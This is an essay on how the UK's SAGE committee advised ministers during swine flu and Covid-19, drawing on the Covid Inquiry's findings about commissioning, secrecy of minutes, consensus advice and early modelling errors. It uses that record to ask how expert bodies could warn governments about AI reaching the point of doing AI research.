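# The UK's SAGE advisory model as a template for expert warnings about AI milestones

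## What SAGE is and how its advice reaches ministers

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is a temporary group of experts that gives British ministers one agreed statement of scientific advice in a crisis. It advised them through the Covid-19 pandemic, and its record there is relevant to how experts should warn about advances in AI. AI systems now help build better AI systems, which then help build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models and advises ministers. If experts conclude that AI has begun to do AI research, should they only advise ministers, or should they announce it publicly themselves?

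An AI milestone warning is an expert body's statement that AI has reached, or will soon reach, a named level of ability, in this case at doing AI research. The experts can give the warning as advice to ministers, which has no effect of its own and leaves ministers to decide what follows. Or they can make a formal declaration, an official finding in their own name that AI has reached a defined level or threshold. The choice affects accountability, the duty of a decision-maker to explain a decision and bear its consequences. When experts only advise, ministers have that duty, at least on paper, but experts who declare that AI has crossed a threshold have made their own decision and will have to defend it.

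SAGE only advises. The Covid Inquiry, the statutory public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett, has examined in unusual detail how SAGE works, so readers can trace a piece of advice from the original question to the minister and see where it failed to get through.

### From BSE to swine flu

British rules on scientific advice owe a good deal to the government's handling of BSE, the fatal cattle disease that spread to people through beef. In 1990 the government set up a committee of independent scientists, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, to advise the agriculture and health departments. A public inquiry under Lord Phillips later found that the committee had ended up giving policy advice on almost every BSE decision, which its members had neither expected nor altogether wanted. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* recounts one result. After watching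 a slaughterhouse demonstration, committee members believed that workers could easily remove the spinal cord without causing contamination, so they advised that no further action was needed. Officials at the agriculture ministry knew that there was contamination, and took the advice to mean that the contamination was no cause for concern.

When the House of Commons debated the Phillips findings, one speaker complained that ministers and officials had relied too heavily on scientific committees for policy (Hansard, 2001). The government had already issued guidelines on scientific advice in 1997 and revised them in July 2000. A draft code of practice for advisory committees followed in March 2001. The Royal Society commended these documents but warned that guidance alone would not ensure that government handled the next such problem well.

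SAGE was first used in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, meeting 22 times between 5 May 2009 and 11 January 2010. The UK's four health ministers asked Dame Deirdre Hine, a physician, to examine the response, and her report, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), reviewed SAGE's performance. Hine thought that some of the trouble over BSE had come from a lack of mutual understanding about what kind of advice the scientists were giving. She distinguished between experts explaining an event to ministers, commenting on or endorsing a policy that government already has in mind, and proposing their own options. She noted that formal endorsement can help public confidence in a decision. Ministers may therefore be tempted to treat an explanation as an endorsement.

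Hine praised the scientists but criticised how their advice reached ministers. At the ministerial crisis committee, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser reported SAGE's views, and the Chief Medical Officer for England then gave a public health view. Ministers heard about the differences between the modellers and the epidemiologists when they should have been using agreed advice to decide what to do. She recommended a process that would give them a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". The consensus form of SAGE's minutes comes from that recommendation.

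### Who calls SAGE, and who sits on it

SAGE does not exist between emergencies. Under the UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), normally only COBR can activate it. COBR is the government's crisis committee, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms and chaired by the Prime Minister or a senior secretary of state. However, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser may call a "precautionary SAGE" to look at an escalating or imminent risk before COBR has met. SAGE's official web page, *About us*, lists eleven activations from 2009 to 2024, including those for the Icelandic volcanic ash of 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident and a reservoir in danger of bursting. Three were precautionary: Zika in 2016, Ebola in 2018 and avian influenza in 2024. An AI milestone warning would most naturally belong to this precautionary phase, which has fewer precedents, because there would be a risk to assess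 but no emergency yet.

SAGE's first Covid meeting, on 22 January 2020, was also precautionary. Patrick Vallance, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, convened it and chaired every meeting that followed. Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England and the government's principal medical adviser, co-chaired because this was a health emergency. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) ran the secretariat.

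SAGE has no permanent members. For the early Covid meetings, Vallance and Whitty drew up the invitation list with the secretariat, choosing people whose fields matched the questions, including some who had modelled earlier epidemics such as Ebola. This let them change the group as the questions changed, but it also meant, as Vallance conceded to the Inquiry, that they tended to pick scientists they already knew of. Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, recommended a register of willing experts, refreshed through open calls. The UK government (2026) replied that GO-Science already kept a register and would improve it, but made open calls only a longer-term ambition.

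People attended as either participants or observers. The participants, who debated the issues, were outside scientists and expert government advisers. Observers came from departments and agencies. They could ask questions or clarify points, but otherwise they listened and reported back to their own organisations. This distinction kept the debate to a workable size and gave departments a way to learn what the scientists thought besides reading the written record.

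Sub-groups did much of the detailed work. SPI-M-O modelled the spread of the virus, comparing results from teams at several universities before passing them to SAGE. SPI-B covered human behaviour. Others dealt with subjects such as social care, ethnicity and how the virus spread indoors. SAGE reviewed their work and remained responsible for combining it.

Planners intended SAGE for short, self-contained emergencies. But between January 2020 and February 2022 it met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work, usually unpaid.

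### From a question to the Prime Minister

SAGE advice usually began with a commission, a request from officials to answer a particular question. In the first months of 2020, most commissions came from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that supported COBR. From May 2020, the Covid-19 Taskforce, also in the Cabinet Office, took over.

Many of the questions were either too broad or vague to answer or asked for more detail than the evidence could support. *Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance* (Vallance, 2023) describes officials asking the modellers for one very specific scenario after another, sometimes changing the request within days because the policy had changed. These requests could overwhelm SPI-M-O. Departments also went straight to the sub-groups instead of through SAGE. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the group on indoor environments, recalled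 such requests arriving from the Cabinet Office with almost impossible deadlines. Whitty told the Inquiry that an early clearing house, with senior scientists and policymakers sorting the requests, would have helped, and Hallett agreed. The process improved in the summer of 2020, when GO-Science and the Taskforce began to sort and track commissions properly. From that December, the head of the Taskforce attended SAGE meetings, which gave the scientists a better idea of which policies were conceivable.

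Another weakness of commissioning, which matters especially for warnings, is that officials can only ask about what they have already thought of. SAGE's sub-groups could partly avoid this problem by setting their own questions, and much of SPI-M-O's research began that way. The Scottish Government's Covid advisory group went further and sent ministers unrequested advice on eight occasions. Its chair, Andrew Morris, counted this freedom among the strengths of an independent group. A body watching for AI milestones would need the same freedom, because its most important advice might be about something no minister had asked about.

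Once the sub-groups had reported, SAGE met to discuss the evidence. Towards the end of each discussion, Vallance usually summed up and asked whether anyone wanted to challenge or change the summary. The agreed version went into the minutes, which were SAGE's formal output. The secretariat drafted them, the co-chairs signed them off, and GO-Science sent them across government. The public could not read them until the end of May 2020.

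Vallance and Whitty then carried the advice to COBR. They also briefed the Prime Minister, the Cabinet Secretary and others in person, including at a regular morning meeting on the latest data. According to Hallett, all of SAGE's contact with decision-makers ran through these two men, and little information came back to the group. John Edmunds, a modeller who took part, described both as scrupulous about not repeating to SAGE what they had heard inside government. This protected the scientists from political pressure but left them with little idea of how their advice was used. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural group, said that working out which decisions the group's advice had affected was almost entirely guesswork. Ministers, for their part, seldom had the chance to question the wider group directly. The arrangement depended heavily on how well two people could convey the group's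 debates. The Inquiry heard that Vallance and Whitty did this well, but nothing in the design guarantees that their successors will.

### The unclear route of March to May 2020

The last step depends on a committee being ready to receive the advice, which became uncertain in mid-March 2020. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat seemed to Vallance to be overwhelmed by the crisis, and the government set up four Ministerial Implementation Groups, covering health, public services, the economy and international affairs. They ran from 16 March to 20 May, which included the start of the first national lockdown.

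SAGE continued to report to COBR whenever COBR met, and Vallance and Whitty took the science directly into regular meetings at 10 Downing Street, so the Prime Minister still heard it. But in Vallance's account, it was "less clear how science advice was feeding into" the work of the four new groups. These groups were leading the response in their own fields, so a minister working on schools or borders needed the evidence as much as the Prime Minister did.

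At the end of May the government replaced the four groups with a strategy committee and an operations committee, both supported by the Taskforce, and Vallance found that the questions reaching the scientists also improved. He concluded that any future structure must have a "single consistent docking point" for SAGE's advice. Hallett likewise called for a clear reporting line from the outset. The UK government now recommends two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations, as the default in a crisis. No emergency on the scale of Covid has yet tested this arrangement. Ministers can easily decide in advance which committee will receive a warning about an AI milestone.

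### The Inquiry's verdict, and the line between advice and decision

Despite these faults, Hallett concluded that SAGE "did work well", that it supplied high-quality scientific advice under intense and sustained pressure, and that it needed no fundamental change. The length and complexity of the pandemic had exposed the weaknesses she listed, which were in recruitment, attendance, commissioning, communication and support for the scientists. She judged the people receiving the advice more harshly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the response of the UK's four governments as often "too little, too late".

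Her verdict is about the advisory system and the general quality of its advice. It does not mean that SAGE was always right, and Vallance himself wrote that the advice was not infallible and that the advisers no doubt got some things wrong. But if good advice reached governments that still acted too late, then whether a warning works must depend on more than the quality of the experts.

SAGE rests on the principle that "science advisers advise and ministers decide," as Vallance told the Inquiry. Cabinet Office guidance from 2012 already held that evidence should inform decisions in an emergency rather than dictate them, and the UK government repeated this in 2024. The reasoning is that ministers have to weigh more than the science. Closing schools also has economic, legal and social consequences, which SAGE had no mandate to rule on, and voters can remove a minister who weighs them badly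 but not an epidemiologist. Hallett added that experts can speak more freely when everyone understands that the decision is not theirs.

In practice, ministers crossed this line, and so did advisers when they saw too little being done about their advice. SAGE had repeatedly said that a survey was needed to measure how many people in the community had the virus. In April 2020 Public Health England, the health protection agency, made clear that it could not run one, and at a SAGE meeting the Office for National Statistics offered to do it. SAGE also set up a sub-group on care homes that spring because its members sensed that urgent work they had called for was not getting done. Vallance, who gave both examples, acknowledged that operational matters were not part of SAGE's role.

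## The unpublished membership and minutes, January to May 2020

For the first four months of the pandemic, people outside government could not distinguish SAGE's advice from ministers' decisions. Ministers said they were "following the science", but the government published only some of the papers SAGE had discussed, and neither its minutes nor the names of those attending. The government did not publish the minutes of SAGE's first Covid meeting, held on 22 January 2020, until 29 May, more than nine weeks after the first national lockdown began.

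### How the information came out

The government released the first batch of SAGE papers on 20 March, three days before Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, announced the lockdown. The press had just reported that a single study from Imperial College London had persuaded the government to change course. In *The UK response to covid-19*, published in January 2021, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee pointed out that the Imperial study was the only item in the batch listed as modelling of interventions. Modellers at several other universities were also supplying SAGE with work, but the list did not show this. Hallett dates a second batch to 30 March. According to the committee, the next substantial release came on 5 May.

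By then the committee had spent weeks asking who sat on SAGE. Its chair, Greg Clark, raised the matter with Vallance at a hearing on 25 March and followed up in writing five days later in *Composition of SAGE and sub-groups informing the Government response to COVID-19* (Clark, 2020). Vallance replied on 4 April in *Composition of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and subgroups* (Vallance, 2020). He gave the size of each sub-group and the members' fields of expertise, and said that they came from more than 20 institutions. He would not name them, but said individuals were free to say they had attended. He said the minutes, papers and names would be published once SAGE had stopped meeting about Covid. SAGE went on meeting until February 2022, so if the government had kept to this plan, the public would have waited about two years.

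Clark wrote again on 20 April to press for the evidence papers. Vallance and Whitty (2020) answered on 23 April that they felt strongly about transparency, which they said helped maintain public trust and let other scientists challenge the evidence. They expected to publish papers about once a month, as authors gave permission. They offered no earlier date for the minutes.

The next day, the Guardian revealed the names of 23 people who had attended SAGE on 23 March, the day of the lockdown announcement. Two of them were political advisers from Downing Street: Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, and Ben Warner, a data scientist who had worked on the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum on EU membership.

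Over the following days, the government gave several different answers about disclosure. On 26 April Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary standing in for Johnson, refused to name the members. He claimed that SAGE already released its advice "a couple of weeks" after discussing it, according to Honeycombe-Foster's *Calls to publish SAGE attendee list rejected amid row over Cummings's role* (2020). The government had released some papers by then, but no minutes. On 27 April Vallance told journalists that he now favoured publishing names sooner and would release the names of those who agreed. On 28 April a minister, Lord Callanan, told the House of Lords that the minutes would still not be published until the pandemic ended, as Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies* (2020) records.

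The government published most of the names on 4 May and more papers the next day. On 29 May it published the minutes of the first 34 meetings. It held back minutes from meetings after 7 May because ministers were still considering the policies involved, according to the Government Office for Science's *Government publishes SAGE minutes*. From then on, minutes and papers usually came out within two weeks of a meeting. The exceptions were for national security and for policy still under active consideration. The second exception became important that autumn, when ministers were considering a short lockdown. *COVID-19 and science advice on the 'Grand Stage'*, a study of the language of the minutes, notes that the government had never before released SAGE minutes during an emergency.

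The published minutes identified the scientists much more fully than the officials. According to Research Professional News' *Officials attending advisory committee meetings remain shrouded in secrecy*, GO-Science removed the names of one of 31 experts and four of the seven observers and officials from the minutes of the 7 May meeting. For 5 May, it named all 31 experts but withheld the names of three of the seven observers and officials. Readers still could not tell which parts of government had been listening, or at what level.

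### Cummings's attendance

The news about Cummings did more than any letter from Parliament to make SAGE's membership a public issue. David Davis, a Conservative MP, called for any non-scientists to be removed, and Labour wanted the government to bar Cummings from the meetings. Sir David King, Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2000 to 2007, said that it would be "simply inappropriate" for Cummings to play a major role. Downing Street replied that political advisers had no role in SAGE's advice. *Number 10 denies Dominic Cummings was a 'member' of Sage science panel* (Buck, 2020) reported that Downing Street denied Cummings was a "member" but accepted that he had attended some meetings.

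The denial was technically correct, because SAGE has no permanent members and Vallance had invited the two men only as observers. But several attendees told the Guardian that Cummings and Warner had actively participated in discussions since February, according to The Irish Times' *Labour urges ban on Cummings attending secret scientific group*. Hallett found that Warner attended on numerous occasions from 20 February and that Cummings attended four meetings in March and April. This count may be incomplete, because Research Professional News found Cummings's name in the minutes of two meetings on 1 May. The minutes give only the agreed advice, so they don't show whether either man influenced it.

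Downing Street had legitimate reasons to have someone there. An adviser who has heard the scientists disagree can tell the Prime Minister how firm a conclusion is, and Hallett thought it useful for officials to attend. But scientists may shape their advice to suit a powerful listener. *Bespoke science*, a paper on temporary advisory committees, cites the historian Lawrence Freedman's concern that the process might be manipulated to produce advice that fitted the government's existing preferences. There is no proof that this happened. If the government had published the attendance list in February, with a note on what observers were allowed to do, it could have defended the arrangement on its merits instead of having to explain a leak.

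### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Vallance told the Covid Inquiry that the government had withheld the minutes because of established practice, concerns about security and ministers' need for confidentiality while they considered their options. He had also mentioned lobbying in his letter to Clark.

SAGE did have an established practice of publishing its minutes after an emergency, as it had after the Zika outbreak of 2016 and the near collapse of the Toddbrook reservoir dam in 2019. But SAGE normally met two or three times in an emergency, and it met only once for Toddbrook. Waiting until an emergency is over does little harm when that takes days or weeks. The government's 2012 SAGE guidance also didn't require officials to wait. It said that government should publish the evidence behind its decisions and that the best time was "often" after the emergency, which left officials to judge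 each case.

The security advice came from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, the government body that then advised on protecting people and sites. Whitty told the Commons committee in April 2020 that the advice reflected SAGE's link to COBR, which handles terrorism and other security matters, and that Covid was not that kind of emergency. He added that neither he nor Vallance objected to disclosure in principle. The committee concluded that the advice had not justified a delay of more than three months in naming participants. The government also applied the precaution inconsistently. The membership of NERVTAG, the standing advisory group on new respiratory viruses, stayed public throughout. The modelling group's membership was public in July 2019, but the government had taken it down by late March 2020.

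Raab also spoke of protecting members from "pressure" and "undue influence". Concern about lobbying was reasonable, since companies stood to gain or lose a great deal from the advice. But a critic quoted in *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers*, an article in the medical journal the BMJ, argued that corporations always find out who is advising government, so secrecy shuts out only the public. The critic was making a general claim and did not show that any company had lobbied SAGE. Still, secrecy has a drawback as a defence against influence, because outsiders cannot check unnamed members for conflicts of interest.

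Ministers' need for confidentiality is the best of the four reasons. If a newspaper prints the advice on closing schools before the Cabinet has discussed it, ministers may have to defend or reject a policy they have not yet considered. Vallance made this point to the House of Lords in July 2020, in the Science and Technology Committee's *The science of Covid-19* (2020). But he concluded only that the advice should come out at the same time as the policy, if not before. By that standard, the government could have published the advice behind the March lockdown in March.

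Practical obstacles also explain some of the delay in releasing research papers. Much of the evidence was unfinished work that other scientists had not reviewed, and Whitty was reluctant to publish it in that state. Its authors had to give permission, and the small secretariat was already under heavy pressure. These obstacles do not explain the delay in releasing the minutes, which GO-Science had already finished.

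At the same Lords hearing, Vallance said that "we definitely made a mistake" in not releasing the minutes and papers quickly, and Whitty called it an error. Vallance later told the Inquiry that publication should have begun at the start. According to Hallett, however, the decision to publish the minutes belonged to the Cabinet Office, and Vallance began the process that led to their release. Vallance had therefore defended the secrecy to Parliament and then apologised for it, although the decision was not his. This was a small matter compared with the decisions on lockdown, but it shows how blame can fall on the adviser whom the public recognises.

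### What the secrecy cost

The clearest loss was outside scrutiny. Vallance's letter of 4 April had said that Public Health England took part in SAGE, but outside specialists could not judge whether this gave SAGE enough public health expertise until the Guardian published the names. *Covid-19* (2020), a news report in the BMJ, quotes Allyson Pollock, a public health doctor, saying that the participants from Public Health England were mostly microbiologists. In her view, SAGE lacked people trained to track a disease through a community and stop it spreading. Gabriel Scally, a professor of public health, made a similar complaint. Vallance disagreed, saying that at least four people from Public Health England attended every meeting and that SAGE called in other specialists when it needed them. Whoever was right, the argument would have been more useful in February, when SAGE could most easily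 have widened its membership.

In *The Lack of Transparency about COVID Science Will have Cost Lives* (2023), Kit Yates, a mathematician and member of Independent SAGE, argues that people died because scientists could not examine how the government was interpreting the evidence. This is plausible, because in a fast-growing epidemic a few days' delay in correcting an error can lead to many more deaths. But showing it would require finding an error that outside scientists would have caught and that ministers would then have corrected in time. Hallett concluded more narrowly that the secrecy harmed public understanding of the advisory process and the scientific community's ability to scrutinise the government's reasoning.

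The effect on trust is harder to judge. Hallett argued that people had to accept severe restrictions and were more likely to do so if they trusted the government and understood its reasons. John Edmunds, the modeller, told her that secrecy leads to speculation, which can turn into distrust. Anne Glover, president of the Royal Society of Edinburgh, made a similar point on television in April 2020. None of them measured how much trust the secrecy destroyed. In July, Whitty told the Lords that polls still showed very high trust in scientists, though he specified that this meant scientists in general, not government scientists. Vallance said at the same hearing that the rumours about SAGE had been "far more exciting and fruitier than the truth". If so, the secrecy made the public suspicious even though the government had little to hide.

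### Independent SAGE

King responded by setting up Independent SAGE, a rival group of unpaid scientists outside government who discussed the evidence in public and published their advice. Susan Michie, a professor of health psychology who took part in it, told the Inquiry that the group formed mainly because of the secrecy over SAGE's membership, minutes and reports. In Research Professional News' *'Independent Sage' aims to show scientists can provide advice*, King says that without transparency the government can claim to be following scientific advice and nobody can tell whether it is.

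The group first met on 4 May 2020. A dozen researchers joined by video call while others contributed through Twitter, and a press conference followed. The government published the names of SAGE's participants the same day. King thought his group was making the government more open, according to Research Professional News' *Former chief scientist David King says the government seems to be listening*. The group may have added to the pressure to publish the names, but Vallance had promised them a week earlier, after the leak and a month of requests from the Commons committee.

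Independent SAGE could challenge the official advice, but it had no formal role and ministers had no duty to answer it. Its members had access to the government data and private discussions behind SAGE's advice only where the government had published them. Whitty nonetheless told the Lords that strong outside challenge was "enormously helpful" in guarding against groupthink, provided that it rested on logic and data. The government had made such challenge harder by withholding the papers.

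### Gaps that lasted into 2021

In January 2021, after the release of the minutes, the Commons committee reported that SAGE had still not published any papers from its first two meetings, and that it was unclear whether any such papers existed. The committee also wanted the names of the senior officials and political advisers who had attended. It said junior officials could remain anonymous as long as the government gave their departments and job titles. It asked for a complete list of attendees within three months of SAGE standing down, or by the end of 2021 if that came sooner.

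The government meanwhile repeated the mistake at the Joint Biosecurity Centre, which it launched in June 2020 to monitor outbreaks. A paper discussed at SAGE in May had urged the centre to be open with the public from its first day, but the centre began work without publishing full details of its advisers. In October, Baroness Harding, who ran the body that was to replace Public Health England, explained that the centre did not produce minutes as SAGE did because it was part of the health department. One of its boards began publishing minutes in December. The committee judged that the government had not fully learned from the trouble over SAGE. Harding's explanation matters for any expert body inside a department, because it would exempt officials from the publication expected of independent committees, even when they do similar work.

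By late 2020 anyone could read most of SAGE's advice to ministers, but the government did not publish the Treasury's advice in the same way. Hallett thought this could have given the false impression that science alone was driving decisions. Publishing only one kind of advice can therefore mislead people about who is responsible for a decision, even when everything published is accurate.

### The danger to named advisers

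The abuse that advisers suffered is the best argument against full openness. Many received threats by email, letter, telephone and social media. In June 2021 two men harassed and assaulted Whitty in St James's Park in London, and he needed close police protection for nine months. Jonathan Van-Tam, a Deputy Chief Medical Officer, told the Inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats. The police asked in the middle of the night whether the family would move out for a few days while officers considered making arrests.

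Outside scientists suffered as well. Julia Gog, a mathematician who took part in SAGE, described abuse from people who regarded scientists as "fair game". Vallance told the Inquiry that newspaper photographers had waited outside houses and that published details could identify a home address. Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish Government without pay, received death threats and said she did not know whether she would join such a group again. Van-Tam feared that others would refuse. Hallett warned that government should not assume scientists would come forward as readily in another emergency.

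Whitty told the Inquiry that publishing scientific advice "should be the default", but that the harm of publishing names could outweigh the benefit of transparency if it put scientists or their families in danger or drove the best people away. This is a reason to protect some individuals, but not to withhold the minutes, which the government could have published in February without any names.

It is also unclear how much of the abuse resulted from publishing the list. Whitty and Van-Tam held senior public posts and appeared at televised press conferences, so they would have been recognisable anyway. Hallett suggested that ministers might have contributed to the hostility by habitually presenting decisions as dictated by science. The case for anonymity is stronger for academics like Gog, who were much less well known beforehand. But even their anonymity has a drawback. In the dispute over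 public health expertise, critics could not learn what they needed from a list of institutions and disciplines. A reasonable compromise would be to publish names by default and let individuals withhold theirs for a stated safety reason, while still publishing their field and any conflicts of interest. The government came close to this in May 2020, when it released names only with permission.

### The Inquiry's remedy and the government's reply

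Hallett dealt with openness and safety in separate recommendations. In the fifth, she asked GO-Science and its counterparts in the devolved governments to draw up standard terms for everyone who joins a scientific advisory group. The terms should explain the role and likely hours, offer payment when the work takes people away from their jobs, and give access to support services and advice on personal and online security. There should also be a procedure for escalating specific security concerns.

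The UK government replied in March 2026 that GO-Science already gave SAGE participants wellbeing support, guidance on dealing with the media and detailed security advice. It added that GO-Science would review the terms by 2027 and work out when to compensate universities and companies whose staff spent long periods on SAGE. Better support would weaken the case for anonymity, because scientists who feel protected have less reason to hide their names. But security advice was not enough for Whitty, who needed police officers, and the government did not say in its reply when an outside scientist could expect the same.

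Her fourth recommendation was that each of the UK's governments should routinely publish its technical advice and the minutes of expert groups at the earliest opportunity during a "whole-system civil emergency", meaning one that affects the whole country and most of government. This would cover economic and social advice as well as science. Governments could withhold material for good reasons, such as commercial confidentiality, personal safety, national security or legal privilege.

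The government said it agreed that clear communication with the public was important, and gave examples such as a website on preparing for emergencies. But advice to households does not reveal what experts have told ministers. On SAGE itself, the government pointed to 2024 guidance under which papers and minutes would be published "as and when appropriate". GO-Science would "endeavour to publish as soon as practicably possible", removing sensitive information where necessary. This is a clear improvement on waiting until the emergency is over, but it sets no deadline.

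The government then added a broader exception, saying that full disclosure might be wrong where novel aspects of an emergency meant that sharing advice "could drive unintended or harmful outcomes". It left "the government of the day" to weigh the risks of sharing against factors such as the nature of the emergency, the maturity of the advice and public opinion.

Covid in January 2020 would easily have met these conditions, because the virus was new, the evidence was immature, and ministers could have argued that early publication would cause panic. A government could therefore repeat the secrecy of 2020 and say it was following the 2026 policy. Public opinion is the most troubling factor because it has no equivalent among Hallett's examples, which were identifiable harms such as a threat to a scientist or the loss of a trade secret. A minister who is allowed to consider public opinion can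 also withhold advice because it would be unpopular or would lead voters to demand action the government does not want to take. The reply does not require ministers to give reasons or let anyone outside government review their decision.

An AI milestone warning would fit the exception even better. The event would be unprecedented, and the evidence might come from a few new tests on a model that its developer had not released. Some secrecy would be justified, since details of how an AI system had sped up research might help others do the same. Hallett's own exceptions for national security and commercial confidentiality could cover those details. But the government's wording would also let ministers withhold the conclusion, on the grounds that the science was unsettled or the public might be alarmed.

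Ministers might not need the exception, because Hallett's recommendation applies during a whole-system emergency and an AI warning would probably come in the precautionary phase. The reply does not commit ministers to publishing anything at that stage, so the public might hear the warning only if the experts were free to publish it themselves.

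## The advice before the first lockdown, February and March 2020

Once the government had published SAGE's minutes, anyone could compare the scientists' advice with what ministers did. In March 2020, ministers closely followed the advice. On 16 March, SAGE first advised introducing distancing measures for the general population as soon as possible, and Boris Johnson asked the public to adopt them that day. The lockdown followed a week later. SAGE had been meeting since 22 January, so much of the delay came before it asked for strict measures.

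### From the first meetings to 23 March

SAGE first concentrated on whether and how soon the virus would take hold in Britain. On 3 February it estimated that travel restrictions might delay a UK epidemic by about five days if they halved the number of infected arrivals, and by ten if they cut it by three-quarters. SAGE thought only a delay of about a month would give the NHS useful time to prepare. On 18 February it noted that Public Health England could handle just five new cases a week and all their contacts, though this might rise to 50. These figures implied that border controls would gain little time and that contact tracing would soon fail, but SAGE did not yet call for anything stricter.

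On 25 February SAGE discussed modelling of four measures: closing schools and universities, isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households, and social distancing. On 5 March it supported isolating people with symptoms and quarantining their households, starting within one or two weeks, with protection for older and vulnerable people to follow. The government told people with symptoms to stay at home from 12 March, within the period SAGE had suggested.

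At its meeting on 13 March, SAGE acknowledged that it had underestimated the epidemic. Data were reaching the modellers five to seven days late, so they had not realised how far the virus had spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* states that by then there were clearly several times more cases than previously estimated, and that merely slowing the spread clearly risked overwhelming the health service. Yet at the same meeting SAGE agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak later.

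The advice changed over the following weekend. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes whiteboards in 10 Downing Street, one with a graph suggesting that without restrictions more than 100,000 people would die in hospital corridors. On 15 March Dominic Cummings told Johnson by WhatsApp that Vallance supported a new plan to prevent the collapse of the NHS. The next day SAGE said that new data, including on intensive care capacity, had changed its view of how quickly to act. On 18 March it advised closing schools nationally, and the government announced the closure that day.

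SAGE met again on 23 March, hours before Johnson announced the lockdown. It concluded that the epidemic would shrink only if compliance with social distancing was high. The minutes record no recommendation for a legal stay-at-home order. Ministers went further than SAGE's written advice, although Vallance and Whitty were also briefing them in person.

### How fast cases were doubling

SAGE also underestimated how quickly the epidemic was growing. In its February advice on travel restrictions, it estimated that halving the number of infected arrivals would delay the epidemic by about five days. Halving arrivals delays an epidemic by one doubling time, so this implied that cases would double about every five days. On 16 March SAGE thought cases might be doubling every five to six days, and two days later it still considered five to seven days a reasonable assumption. On 23 March it reported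 that the number of intensive care patients was doubling every three to four days.

If cases double every *D* days, after *t* days they have multiplied by 2 to the power *t/D*. Different estimates of *D* therefore soon give very different numbers of cases.

| Doubling time | Growth in two days | Growth in a week | Growth in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 1.5 times | 4 times | 16 times |
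| 5 days | 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 7 times |
| 6 days | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 5 times |

Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching a consensus delayed advice by at most two days. If cases doubled every 3.5 days, a two-day delay would mean about 1.5 times as many cases when the advice arrived. That delay mattered, but the other errors mattered more. If the data were five to seven days old, actual cases would be 2.7 to 4 times higher than the data showed, which fits the Inquiry's finding that there were several times more cases than expected. Someone who assumed a six-day doubling time would have expected cases to grow fivefold in the next two weeks, when they were on course to grow sixteenfold.

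The modellers had some excuse, because early studies of the outbreak in Wuhan had suggested doubling times of six or seven days, and Britain was testing too few people to measure its own epidemic well. Hallett accepted that limited data made estimates of the virus's spread and deadliness uncertain in those weeks. But the epidemic could have been growing faster or slower than estimated, and faster growth would leave ministers less time to act.

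Ministers also had to understand what a doubling time meant. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson "just couldn't get it". Telling him that each week of waiting could multiply infections by four might have been clearer. A warning about recursive self-improvement would be just as hard to convey, because progress might be speeding up while experts were agreeing on what to write.

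### One agreed view

SAGE's minutes gave ministers the single agreed statement that Hine had recommended after swine flu. Angela McLean, who succeeded Vallance as Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the Inquiry that a consensus was different from a compromise. Whitty described a consensus as a central view drawn from several disciplines, with the range of opinion around it shown where necessary.

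Jonathan Van-Tam, the Deputy Chief Medical Officer, gave the best argument for this method. He said that if the advisers had brought the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, a range of opinions, Johnson would have asked which one to listen to. The decision would then have been based on one person's judgement rather than on a view that many scientists had tested.

Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, thought SAGE and its sub-groups put too much emphasis on consensus. He argued that a single view gives ministers too few options and steers them towards a particular policy. He also said that officials and ministers did not always hear minority views. Woolhouse told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had never attended a SAGE meeting, so any dissent he voiced had to pass through SPI-M-O's discussions and then SAGE's before reaching a minister.

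Hallett found that the minutes left out minority opinions, some of which could have been significant. Whitty called this a potential weakness but said ministers had two other ways to learn about disagreements. He and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the Prime Minister, and officials who observed SAGE heard the whole debate. Neither fully replaced a written record, because the briefings informed only the people who were there or who later saw a note of them, and Hallett was unsure whether the observers felt able to challenge the minutes.

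She judged the method effective on balance, and thought recording every variation of opinion would have taken too long. But there are options between recording everything and recording only the agreed view. The Scottish Government's advisory group also normally gave consensus advice, but said so when it had not reached consensus. Van-Tam's argument is a good reason not to make ministers choose between experts, but advisers could still add a sentence explaining why some members disagreed.

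It would have been even simpler for SAGE to rate its confidence in its conclusions routinely, which it did only sometimes. Whitty told the Inquiry that SAGE should have marked high and low confidence from the start. If SAGE had marked its 16 March estimate of the doubling time as low confidence and given three days as a plausible lower limit, ministers would have known that cases might grow fivefold in a week. Hallett recommended that future minutes state the group's confidence and explain the causes of uncertainty. She also wanted advisers to present a range of options and leave the choice to ministers.

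### The options modellers neglected

Advisers can offer an option only if someone has studied it. John Edmunds told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdowns in detail. He had not been sure such radical measures were "politically acceptable", so the modellers spent less time on them in early March than they should have.

The modellers censored themselves, though nobody had told them to avoid the subject of lockdown. They guessed what ministers would reject, which left ministers with less evidence about the measure they eventually adopted. Lockdown was already a known option by then, since China had locked down Wuhan in January and Italy had announced a national lockdown on 9 March.

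Hallett blamed the government for not stating its objectives or its "red lines", the measures it would not accept. Clear objectives would have helped, but red lines could have made the problem worse. If the government had said in February that it would not accept a lockdown, the modellers would have had a good reason not to study one. It would be safer for ministers to state their objectives and let the experts study every serious way of achieving them, including ways that ministers currently dislike.

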